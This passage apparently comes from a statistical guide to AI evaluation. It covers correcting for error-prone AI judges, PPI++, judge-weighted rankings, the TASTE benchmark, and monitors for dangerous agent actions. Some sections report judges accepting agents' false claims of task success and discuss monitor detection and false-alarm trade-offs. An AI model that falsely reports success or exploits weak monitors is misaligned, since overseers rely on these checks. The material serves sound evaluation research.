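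The present policy still allows providers to test several variants, and Arena shares those results with them privately. It doesn't require anyone to publish the scores of dropped variants, although this was Singh and colleagues' first recommendation. They also suggested a limit, such as three private variants per provider at a time. Readers can't work out how much to discount a preliminary score without knowing how many variants were tested. A company comparing its own variants can avoid an inflated score by choosing the best one on one set of prompts and scoring it on another.

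## Correcting for judges that make mistakes

The intervals and rankings so far describe what the judge prefers. When an AI model judges in place of human experts, evaluators usually want to know what the experts would have preferred. They can't learn this by collecting more verdicts from the same model, so they also need experts to label some of the items to measure how far the model's verdicts differ from the experts'.

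Suppose the judge in the running example is an AI model, which preferred assistant A on 216 of 400 prompts. The target win rate is now the share of prompts on which experts would prefer A.

### How errors distort a win rate

The judge's sensitivity is the share of the prompts where experts prefer A on which the judge also picks A. Its specificity is the share of the prompts where experts prefer B on which the judge also picks B. The judge's votes for A include correct votes on prompts where A is better and mistaken ones on prompts where B is better, so

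observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms.

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, an observed win rate of 54% for A becomes (0.54 + 0.80 − 1)/0.60, or about 57%. When the two rates are equal, the judge's errors pull the win rate towards 50%, so A's real lead is larger than the observed one. If the sensitivity is 0.85 and the specificity 0.75, the corrected rate is (0.54 + 0.75 − 1)/0.60, or about 48%, and B is the better assistant. The two rates still average 80%, but the judge now favours A. It would pick A on 55% of prompts if the assistants were equally good, and the observed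 54% is slightly below that. A judge might favour A because A writes longer answers, or because of position bias if A's answer always appears first.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's index, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by *J* removes a bias from the estimated lead, but it enlarges the lead and its sampling error by the same factor. With *J* at 0.6, A's lead rises from 4 points to 6.7 and the standard error from 2.5 points to 4.2, so *z* is still 1.6 and the evidence is no stronger.

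The same formula applies when a judge marks single answers as right or wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overrates systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it, so it understates the gap between a weak system and a strong one.

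### Uncertainty in the error rates

In practice the evaluator has to estimate both error rates from a calibration set. Suppose that experts label 200 further prompts from the same source, and that the judge gives its verdict on them too, with these invented results:

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts prefer A** | 88 | 22 |
| **Experts prefer B** | 18 | 72 |

The sensitivity is 88/110 and the specificity is 72/90, both 80%. But each has a standard error of about 4 points, so the data are also compatible with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%, and at those rates B would win.

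Lee and colleagues' interval takes account of this. Write *p* for the observed win rate on *n* prompts, θ for the corrected rate, *q*₁ for sensitivity and *q*₀ for specificity. If experts preferred A on *m*₁ calibration prompts and B on *m*₀, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*².

In the example this gives a standard error of 6.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from 44% to 69%. More than half of the variance comes from the calibration set. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the standard error would still be 4.7 points.

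Using the 200 expert labels alone gives a better estimate than using them only to correct the judge. Experts preferred A on 110 of the 200 prompts, which is 55% with a standard error of 3.5 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than the labels alone. If verdicts are unlimited, the systems are evenly matched, and the judge's sensitivity equals its specificity, both rates must exceed about 85%. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

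In simulations with a judge sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy where the two kinds of error cancelled. Lee and colleagues also show how to shorten the corrected interval by choosing which answers to label. If the judge in this simulation accepts half of all answers, the calibration set should contain about 1.7 wrong answers for every right one.

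### Prediction-powered inference

A simpler correction, which doesn't need the two error rates, adds the average gap between human and judge on the calibration set to the judge's average on the large set. In the example, experts preferred A on 55% of the calibration prompts and the judge preferred it on 53%, a gap of 2 points. Adding that to the judge's 54% on the other prompts gives 56%.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who also worked on Arena's rating methods, and four colleagues introduced this approach, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Its estimates are unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the calibration items are a random sample of the items of interest.

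The variance of the corrected estimate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* plus the variance of the human-minus-judge gap divided by the size of the calibration set. The gap is +1 on 22 prompts, −1 on 18 and zero on the rest, so its variance is 0.20, not much below the expert labels' variance of 0.25. The standard error is 4.0 points, again larger than when using the expert labels alone.

The tuned version, called PPI++, fixes this problem by controlling how much the judge counts. It starts from the human average and adjusts it:

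human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled items − judge's average on calibration items).

The judge preferred A on 54% of the 400 prompts but only 53% of the 200, which suggests that the calibration sample happened to be slightly unfavourable to A. If λ is 1, the adjustment counts in full and the result is ordinary prediction-powered inference. If λ is 0, the evaluator ignores the judge. The variance is lowest when λ is

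[*n*/(*n* + *m*)] × Cov(human, judge) / Var(judge),

where *m* is the size of the calibration set. Here that is 2/3 × 0.60, or 0.40, and the estimate is 55.4% with a standard error of 3.1 points.

| Method | A's win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncorrected | 54.0% | 2.5 points | 49.1–58.9% |
| Error-rate correction | 56.7% | 6.3 points | 44.3–69.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 56.0% | 4.0 points | 48.1–63.9% |
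| Expert labels alone | 55.0% | 3.5 points | 48.1–61.9% |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 55.4% | 3.1 points | 49.4–61.4% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it estimates the judge's preferences rather than the experts'. The tuned estimate is in effect an average of the experts' 55.0% and the error-rate correction's 56.7%, each weighted by one over its variance, so in large samples it is never worse than either.

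Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no standard estimator has a lower variance than the tuned version in large samples. Maximum likelihood, which fits the true rate and both error rates to all the data at once, achieves the same variance. For ratings on a scale, an evaluator can lower the variance further by estimating the average human score separately for each rating the judge gives, because human scores may not rise in a straight line with the judge's ratings.

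### How many human labels a judge can save

The precision of the tuned estimate depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. With *m* human labels and *n* further items that only the judge has seen, the estimate is as precise as one from

*m* / [1 − ρ² × *n*/(*n* + *m*)]

human labels. In the example ρ² is 0.36, so 200 expert labels and 400 judge verdicts are worth about 263 expert labels. With unlimited verdicts the fraction *n*/(*n* + *m*) approaches 1, and the formula approaches *m*/(1 − ρ²), or 311 labels. More verdicts from the same judge can't take the evaluator past that limit.

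An agreement rate of 80% sounds high, but a coin toss would agree with the experts half the time. When the systems are evenly matched and the judge's errors are even-handed, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one, and the saving depends on its square:

| Agreement with experts | ρ² | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 119 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 156 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 196 |
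| 90% | 0.64 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 526 |

By this calculation, GDPval's automated grader, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, could make 100 expert comparisons as informative as about 111. The benefit is smaller when experts strongly prefer one system. If they preferred A on 90% of prompts, a judge with 80% sensitivity and specificity would have a ρ² of only 0.17.

The limit applies when the evaluator uses only the judge's verdict. The judge's stated confidence or the type of prompt may help predict the human label and so raise the correlation. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates from earlier work could also do better, but only if those rates still apply.

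Arawjo suggests as a rule of thumb that ρ² should be at least 0.4, and that a judge with ρ² below 0.2 isn't worth using. Even at 0.4, 30 human labels and 270 further judge scores are only as informative as 47 human labels. The method therefore helps mainly with very good judges or very large datasets.

### When the error rates differ

When graders mark answers separately, measuring a judge's error rates on one system and using them for every system saves expensive labelling but can make a comparison much less accurate. Suppose A and B are each right on 70% of questions, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers from both. It rejects 80% of A's wrong answers but only 60% of B's, which are more persuasive. The judge then passes 69% of A's answers and 75% of B's. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on A gives 70% for A and 79% for B, which increases B's false lead from 6 points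 to almost 9.

If the correction uses the same judge error rates for both systems, the corrected difference between them is the raw difference divided by *J*, so the correction can never change which system is ahead. If the judge's favouritism has put the wrong system first, the correction makes that system's apparent lead larger.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case like this on MMLU-Pro, where an answer key gives the true accuracies. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

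| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Only the tuned version, with separate calibration labels for each model, identified the right winner, and even its interval did not contain the true lead. Doubling the number of calibration labels didn't help. Random calibration samples shouldn't cause a consistent error of that size, so the particular split of the questions may partly explain it.

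Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system and the difference in *J* between systems, with confidence intervals. A large difference rules out shared error rates, but assuming them can still be unsafe when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the difference in *J* was not significant and the models were only 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points.

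Pairwise judgements have the same problem if the evaluator applies one pair of systems' error rates to another pair. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini had a *J* of 0.43 when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 0.14 when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 labelled votes, so the true difference could be smaller.

The calibration items may also differ from the test items. Suppose that A and B are equally good on the test prompts, and that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80. The judge then picks A 50% of the time, which is correct. But on an old calibration set, experts preferred A 75% of the time and the judge picked A only 65% of the time. Prediction-powered inference adds this 10-point gap and gives an estimate of 60%. The error-rate correction gives (0.50 + 0.80 − 1)/0.60, which is 50%. Lee and colleagues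 show that the error-rate correction stays unbiased when only the share of right answers changes between the calibration and test sets, whereas the prediction-powered methods do not.

That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change too, for example because the new prompts are harder to judge. Having experts label a fresh random sample of the test items for each comparison avoids both problems, and the tuned version is then the best choice. The error-rate correction is mainly useful when an evaluator has to reuse old labels or has deliberately labelled extra wrong answers.

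### The estimators on real and simulated data

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues compared the estimators on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. The team used a random 10% of the human votes as the calibration set, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The intervals were meant to contain the true win rate 90% of the time.

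| Method | Actual coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncorrected | from 0% to nearly 100% | not comparable |
| Error-rate correction | 100% | 76–96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | slightly above 90% | 35–44 points |
| Tuned version or maximum likelihood | close to 90% | 27–30 points |

The uncorrected intervals did well only where the judge's errors happened to cancel. The error-rate correction was safe, but its intervals were 90 points wide and excluded almost nothing. The tuned version was clearly the best of these methods, but 41 to 49 human votes alone would give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide, so these judges were too weak to reduce the number of human labels needed.

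The methods ranked in the same order in their simulations. With 2,000 items, of which 1% to 10% had human labels, the tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, intervals from the error-rate correction were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

Researchers often check that an AI judge agrees well with human raters, then run ordinary significance tests on its scores as if people had given them. In Arawjo's simulations for the evalstats package, published in September 2026, these tests produced the most false positives on 1-to-5 ratings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a level that researchers call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that such a judge's scores have little random noise to mask its bias, so the bias shows up as a significant difference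 between systems. Yes-or-no verdicts were safer, but tests on verdicts from a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (agreement adjusted for chance) could still give false positives about 37% of the time.

Arawjo built prediction-powered versions of nine standard tests, including the paired *t*-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Their false positive rates stayed close to 5% across more than 2,000 simulated scenarios per test. In simulations with three systems, these versions had about 9 percentage points more power on average than tests using only the human labels.

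The correction can prevent false positives, as a demonstration on real data shows. Six AI judges scored 860 student essays on four topics. Their average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained human raters' scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges' agreement with a sample of the human ratings was "substantial" (kappa = 0.66). With 30 human ratings per topic for calibration, the corrected test gave p = 0.31. Across 300 random selections of calibration essays, it found a significant difference 5% of the time.

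For the correction to work, evaluators must choose the calibration items at random and must not use them to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then make fewer errors on them than on other items. Arawjo recommends 30 or more labels per system and sets 15 as the minimum. A judge that matches all 30 labels could still be wrong almost 10% of the time, but the correction treats it as flawless. To address this, Arawjo suggests adding two artificial items for each system, on which the judge errs once in each direction.

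### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

An evaluator without a calibration set may still be able to put bounds on the judge's error rates. If the sensitivity and specificity in the running example are both between 0.75 and 0.85, the corrected win rate ranges from 48%, when the judge is as biased towards A as those bounds allow, to 65%, when it is as biased towards B. Either system could therefore be the better one, even before accounting for sampling error. If the two rates are known to be equal, the range shrinks to between 56% and 58%, so knowing that the judge is equally accurate in both directions can matter more than knowing exactly how accurate it is.

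*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds such limits into maximum likelihood. The method calculates a 75% Bayesian interval for each error rate from the human labels, then finds the best fit to all the data with both rates inside their intervals. This adds some bias but reduces variance. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that treated verdicts separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

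Limits that come from the same labels add no new information, so the gain comes from ruling out extreme values. They will sometimes rule out the true value too, since a 75% interval should miss it about a quarter of the time. The method is more convincing when the limits come from earlier studies of the judge on similar work.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's estimated error rates to certify that a system's failure rate is below a threshold. The method converts the threshold into the rate at which the judge would flag responses, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of acceptable responses. For a system exactly at the threshold, the judge would flag 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14%, of responses.

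If the evaluator knew the error rates exactly and had 10,000 verdicts, a system could pass with up to 13.4% of its responses flagged. If the evaluator estimated the error rates from 100 failures and 100 acceptable responses, the limit would fall to 9.3%. A flawless system would then usually fail, because the judge flags 10% of acceptable responses. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from not knowing the error rates the "oracle gap", and found that it was large for every practical method they tested.

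### The choice of judge and wording

Calibration corrects one judge under one set of instructions. Without human labels, an evaluator can at least measure how much the result depends on that choice. Messing calls this approach total evaluation error, after a similar idea in survey research. In a small pilot study, several judges score the same items under several wordings, and a statistical model divides the variance between the sources. With *N* items, *V* wordings and *M* judges, the main terms in the variance of the average score are

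σ²<sub>item</sub>/*N* + σ²<sub>wording</sub>/*V* + σ²<sub>judge</sub>/*M* + σ²<sub>wording×judge</sub>/(*VM*) + σ²<sub>item×judge</sub>/(*NM*).

The usual standard error includes only noise that shrinks as *N* grows, so it was 53% to 70% too small in Messing's data, and coverage in his Arena experiment fell as he added matches. Intervals that included all the terms kept coverage at 95% or above.

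The same formula shows where to spend money. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats of every verdict cost 120 times as much but reduced the error by only a further 5%. For Arena matches, averaging over three judges and five wordings raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated answers. When they compared answers directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

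Averaging also makes results harder to manipulate. Messing estimated how many rating points a company would gain by testing 27 equally good variants and publishing only the highest-rated one. With about 3,500 votes per model, the gain was 10 points with human voters and 41 with one AI judge using one wording. Averaging over judges and wordings reduced the 41-point gain to 7.

These intervals are for the average verdict of a panel of AI judges, so the estimated error doesn't include faults that all the judges share.

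### Rankings that weight judges by reliability

A panel usually includes better and worse judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate how much each judge's verdicts are worth from the verdicts alone. They extend the Bradley-Terry model so that the probability that judge *k* prefers system *i* to system *j* is

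1 / (1 + e<sup>−γ<sub>*k*</sub>(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − θ<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>),

where θ is a system's score and γ<sub>*k*</sub> measures how well the judge distinguishes strong systems from weak ones. A judge with γ near zero is close to tossing a coin, and its verdicts hardly affect the scores.

The model can estimate γ without reference labels because all the judges compare the same systems. Suppose one judge prefers the stronger of two systems 88% of the time and another does so 73% of the time, which correspond to log-odds of about 2 and 1. If the first judge's log-odds are also twice as large for every other pair, its γ must be twice as large. The data can't separate the overall size of γ from the spread of the scores, since doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged. Xu and colleagues therefore fix the average of log γ at zero. They also fix the average score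 at zero. The method needs at least two systems that differ in quality, because any judge would choose at random between equally good systems.

If the model is right and every judge sees every pair equally often, an unweighted ranking will reach the same order as a weighted one given enough data. Weighting helps when data are limited or when judges see different pairs. In a test with six weak judges and two strong ones, weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the reference was the weighted ranking from the full dataset, which favours the weighted method.

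A comparison with human votes is better evidence. For 20 older Arena models and ten AI judges, the weighted ranking correlated at 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted one. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, its place in the human ranking. But its score was only 0.003 above Claude-v1's, and both had intervals of about ±0.21.

The parameter γ measures agreement with the judges' combined ranking. Suppose that experts prefer B to A, but nine of ten judges prefer A because its answers are longer. The model will rank A first and treat the tenth judge, who agrees with the experts, as unreliable. The weighting then makes the shared error worse because it reduces the influence of the judge who was right.

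Reversing the sign of every score and every γ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the verdicts alone can't show whether a panel is good or consistently prefers the worse answer. Xu and colleagues rule out the second case by assuming that γ is positive for every judge. They also assume that the judges' errors are independent once the scores are known, and leave shared biases to future work. Judges from different model families may share fewer faults, but only reference labels can show whether the panel as a whole is wrong.

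### Prediction-powered rank sets

Human labels can correct a whole ranking, just as they can correct a single win rate. The prediction-powered ranking method of Chatzi and colleagues combines a few human comparisons with many AI verdicts. It estimates each system's average win rate against the others and corrects these rates together. It then builds rank intervals from the differences between the rates, the same way as when only human votes are used.

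Suppose that an AI judge gives three systems average win rates of 58%, 52% and 40%, from so many comparisons that sampling error is negligible. The order according to the judge is then clear. After correction with human labels, the rates are 54%, 55% and 41%, and the difference between any two has a standard error of 3 points. With a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, a difference must exceed 7.2 points to be statistically significant. The third system is still last, but either of the other two could be first.

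The limit on saving human labels applies here too. A judge that agrees with experts 80% of the time can make the intervals at most 20% narrower than with human labels alone, because √(1 − 0.36) is 0.8. If two systems are too close to tell apart with the available human labels, adding such a judge's labels will rarely show which is better.

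## Comparing reward models, judges and monitors

So far, the reason to study a judge's errors has been to correct for them when comparing two systems. To choose between two judges, two reward models or two monitors, an evaluator needs to compare the errors themselves.

### What makes an oversight model better

The usual measure is agreement with reference labels. The AI judge in the running example agreed with the experts on 160 of the 200 calibration prompts. Suppose a rival judge agrees on 168. The rival alone is right on 22 prompts, and the old judge alone is right on 14. McNemar's test gives *z* = 8/√36 = 1.3 and a p-value of 0.18, so these labels aren't enough to tell which judge is better. Only the 36 prompts on which the judges disagree affect this result, because judges that pick the same answer are either both right or both wrong. An evaluator who wants to know only which judge is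 better therefore doesn't need expert labels for the other 164.

Agreement counts every error equally, which makes it a poor measure when one kind of error is much worse or one kind of case is rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and an evaluator tests three invented monitors:

| Monitor | Dangerous actions caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 of 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
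| Cautious | 8 of 10 | 100 | 99.0% |
| Sensitive | 9 of 10 | 500 | 95.0% |

The useless monitor has the highest accuracy. Of the other two, the sensitive monitor catches one more dangerous action and raises 400 more false alarms, so it is better only if catching that action is worth the time to review 400 harmless ones. Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is higher for the sensitive monitor, at 0.85 compared with 0.79. But with 10 dangerous actions and 9,990 harmless ones, choosing by this index implicitly treats one catch as worth 999 false alarms.

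People use reward models to train other models or to pick the best of several answers, but the reward model that agrees most often with the labels may not produce the best results.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Errors in the reference labels make good oversight models look worse and hide the differences between them. If there are two possible verdicts and the labels' errors are independent of the model's, then

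apparent accuracy = true accuracy × label accuracy + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − label accuracy).

With labels that are 80% correct, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 74%. The second term covers items on which the model and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. A model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 68%, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 10 points to 6. Even a perfect model would score only 80%.

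The smaller gap is much harder to detect. If the two models also make their errors independently of each other, they disagree on 26% of items, however good the labels are. A paired test then needs about 196 items for 80% power if the labels are perfect, and about 558 if 80% of them are correct.

Label errors that are independent of the models' errors leave the better model ahead on average, but errors that a model shares with the labellers can reverse the order. Suppose again that 20% of the labels are wrong. A model that is right on 90% of items, including all the mislabelled ones, has an apparent accuracy of only 70%. A model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the labellers is right on 80% of items but has an apparent accuracy of 100%.

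A reward model could share errors with the test labels if it learned from the same raters who wrote them, or if AI models wrote them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models score a right answer above three wrong ones. For the factual questions, two AI models labelled the answers, and the team kept a label only if both agreed. A reward model that made the same errors as both would get credit for them. To look for shared errors, an evaluator can ask better-qualified experts to recheck a random sample of the items on which two oversight models disagree.

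### TASTE and its 92 pairs

When a task has no answer key, an evaluator can only measure how often an AI judge agrees with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark for one such task, judging proposals for AI safety research. It was published in August 2026 through Anthropic's fellowship programme.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, four researchers to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and said how confident they were. Before the discussions, researchers from different discussion pairs agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% for preferences a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion.

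To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues took pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored with strong confidence after discussion, and kept those whose scores differed by at least 2 points. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The reference label for each pair is one researcher's preference, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

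The estimate of human performance therefore measures how often another researcher would agree with the label. For many pairs, nobody else had scored both proposals, so the team drew a score for each proposal at random from researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, and treated the higher score as a preference. Leaving out ties, these preferences matched the label on 77% of 85 pairs. A more typical calculation uses only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues report that it gives 83%, but it covers only 50 pairs, and sampling error could easily explain the difference. The human estimate also depends on the rule for enforcing the limit of ten. When the team randomly chose most of the pairs to drop, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%.

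Neither figure is the highest possible score. If one proposal in each pair is better, and two equally accurate researchers make independent errors, they will agree about 77% of the time when each is right 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A perfect judge would then score 87% against these labels, and a model that scored 60% would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* asked whether the comparison was fair, since the researchers could discuss their judgements with a colleague and the models could not. The objection is reasonable, because both the labels and the scores behind the researchers' 77% date from after the discussions. A researcher working alone would probably score lower.

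### Could the best model be guessing?

Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the highest of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested. Its standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92), or 5.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%. A test against chance gives a p-value of about 0.06. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from guessing, the benchmark would need (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.10)², or about 195 independent pairs.

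Picking the best of many models weakens the evidence further. A model that guesses on 92 pairs scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If 20 independent models all guessed, the highest score would be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, or 60%. The observed scores run from 41% to 60%, with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points, which is almost exactly what guessing would produce.

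These calculations treat the pairs as independent, but the proposals recur. Four of them appear in ten pairs each, making up 40 of the 92 pairs. A model that misjudges one of the four could lose up to 11 points. If verdicts on pairs that share one of these proposals have a correlation of 0.2, the 92 pairs carry about as much information as 52 independent ones, even ignoring the other repeats. Fable 5's interval then widens to about ±13 points.

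On the 52 pairs without these four proposals, Fable 5 scored 62%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 56% to 40%. The human estimate fell to about 70%, and 52 pairs are too few to establish its 8-point lead over Fable 5.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time. On the 74 pairs that combined proposals for different research questions, it scored 69% when it could see the questions. If those pairs were independent, this would be significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 19 models. Fable 5 plausibly has some skill, but a new set of pairs that shared no proposals would be a much better test.

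### What a score below chance could mean

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest score on TASTE, at 41%. If 19 models were all guessing, the lowest would typically score about 40%, so luck is enough to explain this result.

Luck is a less convincing explanation for the low scores on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. When the question was visible, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% on these pairs, and Fable 5 scored 31%. The models may well share errors, so this is much weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be. But Baig and colleagues also found a likely cause. The instructions told judges to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, yet the models' written reasons relied mainly on this in 42% of verdicts on same-question pairs, compared with 5% on other pairs. Hiding the question raised the average score of five models on the same-question pairs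 by 17 points.

A judge that reliably scores below chance has information about the labels, because reversing its verdicts would put it above chance. It may be applying a criterion that conflicts with the one used for the labels, as seems to have happened here. A software error that swaps the two answers would have the same effect. The labels could also be wrong, especially when one person wrote many of them. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by reading the judge's reasons and asking new experts to label the pairs it got "wrong".

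The way the team selected proposals may also have kept scores low. Claude Opus 4.6 graded large batches of its own proposals and kept the ones it rated highest, so the researchers saw few that it had rated poorly. That would leave fewer differences for a similar model to detect, which would push scores towards 50% but not below it.

### Judges that accept failed work

Judging what an agent has done differs from comparing two texts, because the agent's own account may be wrong. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI judges on 1,019 recorded runs of agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers resolved their disagreements. The agents succeeded in 43% of the runs.

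All the judges accepted failed runs as successes far more often than they rejected successful ones, particularly when the agent had reported the task complete. They relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. On a set of 284 hard runs, the best judge scored below 70% and the average was 52%, barely better than a coin toss. Most of these runs were ones the human labellers had disagreed on, so the reference labels for this set are also less certain.

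Overall accuracy can hide leniency, because it depends on how often the agents succeed. Suppose a lenient judge accepts 95% of successful runs but rejects only 75% of failed ones, and a strict judge does the reverse:

| Share of runs that succeed | Lenient judge's accuracy | Strict judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 91% |
| 43% | 84% | 86% |
| 80% | 91% | 79% |

The ranking of two judges by accuracy can change with the mix of successes and failures, even when each judge's error rates stay the same. An evaluator should therefore report each judge's error rates on successes and failures separately, and calculate accuracy for the mix expected in use.

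Leniency does the most damage when developers use a judge to select runs for training. If an agent succeeds on 20% of its tasks, 51% of the runs the lenient judge accepts are failures, compared with 21% for the strict judge.

Cost also matters, because training can require millions of verdicts. Sun, Cheng and colleagues considered the most reliable models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, too expensive for this. They trained two smaller judges, with extra attention to false claims of success. These were nearly as accurate as the best models, at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost. On a fixed budget, a slightly less accurate judge that can check every run may be more useful than a better one that can check only a small share of them.

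### Monitors at the same false-alarm rate

Any monitor can catch more incidents by flagging more actions, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Most monitors give each action a suspicion score, and the evaluator chooses the score above which an action is flagged. To compare two monitors fairly, the evaluator sets their thresholds so that both flag the same share of harmless actions, perhaps 1%, and then compares how many incidents each one catches. That share should be based on how many alarms people have time to review.

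Suppose that at this setting one monitor catches 45 of 50 true incidents and another catches 40. Both catch the same 37, the first alone catches another 8, and the second alone catches another 3. The exact form of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.23, so the 10-percentage-point lead is not significant. If the same proportions held in a larger test, the evaluator would need about 165 incidents for 80% power, no matter how many harmless actions the test included.

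The evaluator still needs harmless actions to set the thresholds. If a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 harmless actions, its observed false-alarm rate is 1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. One monitor may seem to catch more incidents only because its threshold is slightly too low. To account for this uncertainty, the evaluator can resample both the harmless actions and the incidents, reset the thresholds each time, and recalculate the difference in detection.

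Some monitors give only a yes-or-no verdict, which makes their false-alarm rates harder to match. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI monitors can tell when a coding agent has made a decision that its user should check. One test used 50 real sessions that contained such a decision and 50 that did not. The monitors read either the raw record of a session or a graph of related actions and evidence that a program had built from it.

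| Monitor | Input | Decisions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | raw record | 90% | 88% |
| Kimi K3 | raw record | 50% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | raw record | 46% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | graph | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | graph | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | graph | 54% | 16% |

By detection alone, Luna is far ahead. But with the raw record it flagged almost everything, and its alarms carried hardly any information.

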